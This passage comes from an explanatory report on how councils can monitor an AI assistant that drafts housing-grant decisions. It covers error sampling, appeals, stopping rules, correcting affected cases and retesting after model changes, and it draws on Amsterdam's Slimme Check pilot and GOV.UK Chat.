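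For a large system, the chance depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of cases. The 40 hours that covered every application in the pilot is enough for 400 reviews a month, which is only 1 per cent of 40,000 but still a useful sample.

The councils already expect some errors, so a single one isn't a reason to stop. They need to know whether the rate has risen. Suppose they investigate whenever a monthly sample of 100 contains five or more errors. If the true rate stays at 2 per cent, they will have a false alarm in about 5 per cent of months. But if the rate doubles to 4 per cent, they will detect the rise in only 37 per cent of months. If they instead sample 400 and investigate at 14 or more errors, false alarms fall to about 3 per cent of months and the chance of detecting a doubling rises to 73 per cent.

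Random sampling often misses faults that affect small groups. A fault in one application in a thousand would affect 40 people a month, but a random sample of 400 would have only a 33 per cent chance of including any of them. The councils also need risk-based sampling, in which staff check more of the cases where errors are likely or would be serious. These might include refusals, incomes near the limit and applications on which repeated runs disagreed. GDS similarly uses software to flag possible problems in live conversations for people to review.

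Staff have to keep the results of the two samples separate, because only the random sample estimates the overall error rate. If they find 4 errors in 200 random cases and 20 in 200 risky ones, the combined figure of 6 per cent is not a good estimate of the error rate for either the whole system or the risky group.

### Complaints and reversals

Complaints are easy to count, and applicants know things about their circumstances that reviewers don't. But most people who receive a wrong decision may never complain. If one in 20 of them appeals, the pilot's eight errors a month would produce an appeal about every ten weeks, so three months without one would be weak evidence that the decisions were right. The 800 errors a month across the hundred councils would produce about 40 appeals a month, enough to show a pattern.

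The reversal rate is the share of appeals in which the council changes its decision. If 100 people appeal and 40 succeed, the reversal rate is 40 per cent, but those 40 cases are only 0.1 per cent of the month's decisions. Both figures differ from the error rate, which in this example is 2 per cent. People who receive a grant by mistake rarely appeal, so both figures leave out nearly all errors in applicants' favour.

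Staff should record the reason for each reversal. If three successful appeals in a week concern the same paragraph of guidance, that justifies a search for similar cases, even if the week's total is normal. But the councils can't rely on appeals alone to find errors. If applicants have three months to appeal, an outdated income limit could cause 4,800 wrong refusals before all the appeals against the first month's decisions have arrived.

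The rate at which officers overrule the assistant is harder to interpret, because it could fall if the assistant has improved or if officers have stopped reading its output. Checking the random sample can help show which has happened, provided that the checkers didn't approve the cases themselves.

### When to stop

As with the release thresholds, the head of housing should write down in advance which results will stop the expansion, who can order a halt, and how staff will handle applications during the halt.

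Amsterdam stopped a pilot that had done well on some of its measures. The city's Slimme Check ("Smart Check") algorithm selected applications for social assistance that might need further investigation. It used 15 data points, and an employee checked the applications it selected, according to algoritmes.overheid.nl, the Dutch government's register of algorithms. According to the research platform openresearch.amsterdam, the city ran the pilot from April to August 2023 to detect unlawful applications more effectively, wrongly select fewer people, reduce bias and make the process easier to explain.

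The evaluators found that the algorithm seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but they couldn't determine whether it discriminated. In November 2023 the responsible alderman, Groot Wassink, ended its development because the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. Council members backed him in April 2024.

The city thus made avoiding discrimination a fixed requirement and demanded evidence that the algorithm met it. One objection is that the old method wrongly selected more people and may also have been biased, and that no method, human or automated, could meet a standard of certainty. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had advised the project, argued that the algorithm risked automating unequal treatment and that the city hadn't shown enough benefit to justify that risk. A council of residents and interest groups had also advised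 against it in 2022. Stopping was defensible on those grounds, but the city would have done better to set a measurable condition than to require certainty.

For the housing assistant, such a condition could be that no group has a wrong-refusal rate more than one percentage point above the average. The pilot couldn't test this for small groups. A group that makes up 5 per cent of applicants would account for about 20 of 400 applications, and a 2 per cent error rate would mean fewer than one error among those 20.

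A council with a stopping rule also needs people to do the work after the system stops. If an officer takes half an hour per application, deciding 40,000 a month by hand takes 20,000 hours, and councils that have cut their teams can't do it. They could more realistically stop part of the system. If officers decided only the 6,000 likely refusals by hand, they would need 3,000 hours a month, and the assistant could keep drafting awards.

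### Finding and correcting every affected case

Stopping the system protects future applicants but doesn't help those it has already harmed. Suppose the councils find after three months that the assistant used an outdated income limit. They have made 120,000 decisions, and re-examining all of them would take 60,000 hours. With the provenance record, they can narrow the search to applicants whose incomes fall between the outdated and correct limits and whose runs used the outdated passage. That leaves about 4,800 cases, which would take 2,400 hours to re-examine.

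It is safer to choose which old applications to reopen by what the assistant used, and to treat a rerun of them all on the corrected system as extra evidence. Reopening only those whose label changes in the rerun is quick, but Suzuki warns that a changed output isn't always meaningful and that an unchanged one may still be affected. Some labels will change by chance, and an officer may have copied the old limit into a letter even where the label was right.

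An officer with authority then decides each case again, and the council writes to the applicant without waiting for an appeal. Staff should also look for copies of the error in other records, such as a rent-arrears file that notes the refusal.

Privacy protections can make this harder. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* reports that GDS keeps GOV.UK Chat logs for 12 months but stores them separately from users' login identities. GDS could therefore search for wrong answers about childcare, but might not be able to contact the people who received them. It could instead show a correction to everyone who opens the app.

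### Changes that call for retesting

A release decision covers the system that the council tested, and that system will change. Five kinds of change call for new tests.

| Change | Example | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier moves the assistant to a newer model | The full set of test applications, several times each |
| Serving route | The same model runs through another cloud service | The same set, comparing cited passages as well as labels |
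| Source documents | The council loads new guidance | Applications the new rule affects, on both sides of its start date, and a sample of others |
| User population | A council with many self-employed applicants joins | New test applications from that population |
| New use | Officers stop reviewing awards, or staff use the assistant for another grant | The release decision again, starting with the consequences of an error |

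The last kind of change is the easiest to miss, because the software may stay the same. GDS will face several of these changes, as it plans to try GOV.UK Chat on the government website, upgrade its models and experiment with agents that do things for users. GOV.UK Chat's accuracy score for answering questions in the app will be little evidence that an agent can safely submit a form.

Heavier traffic can also change an AI's outputs. Suzuki reduced the amount of text that a server processed in one step and reran 776 assessments. Six to eight labels changed when the server handled 8 or 16 assessments at once, but none changed when it handled them one at a time.

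Suppliers don't always announce changes, so the council should ask for notice in the contract and also run a few test applications every week.

### Telling a real change from ordinary variation

Repeated runs can give different answers on different days or through different routes, so one different answer after an update is weak evidence that the update changed the system's behaviour. To check for such changes, the council can keep a fixed set of test applications with known answers, as GDS does for its chatbot.

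Suppose the council keeps the 299 applications from its release test. It runs each one five times and counts it as a pass if all five answers are right. It then repeats the test without changing anything. If six applications switch between pass and fail, the ordinary variation is six applications.

After the supplier installs a new model, the council runs the set again, and the results for 12 applications change. The direction of the changes matters more than their number. If the new model were neither better nor worse, each change would be equally likely to be a new failure or a new pass. Seven or more new failures would then occur by chance 39 per cent of the time, so a result of seven new failures and five new passes would be unremarkable. Ten or more would occur only about 2 per cent of the time, so if the council sees ten new failures and two new passes, it should suspect that the model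 has got worse at this work.

Overall scores aren't enough to catch serious errors. If all the earlier runs correctly approved an eligible applicant and the new model refuses them five times out of five, staff should find out why, even if the overall score has improved.

The fixed set can also help explain a rise in errors in the random sample of live cases. If the assistant also scores worse on the fixed set, it has probably changed. If it scores the same, the cause is more likely to be a change in the applications, such as a new type of payslip, or a rule that the fixed set doesn't cover. Staff should then add examples of the new problem to the tests and report results for the old and new cases separately, because a combined score could fall simply because the test has become harder.
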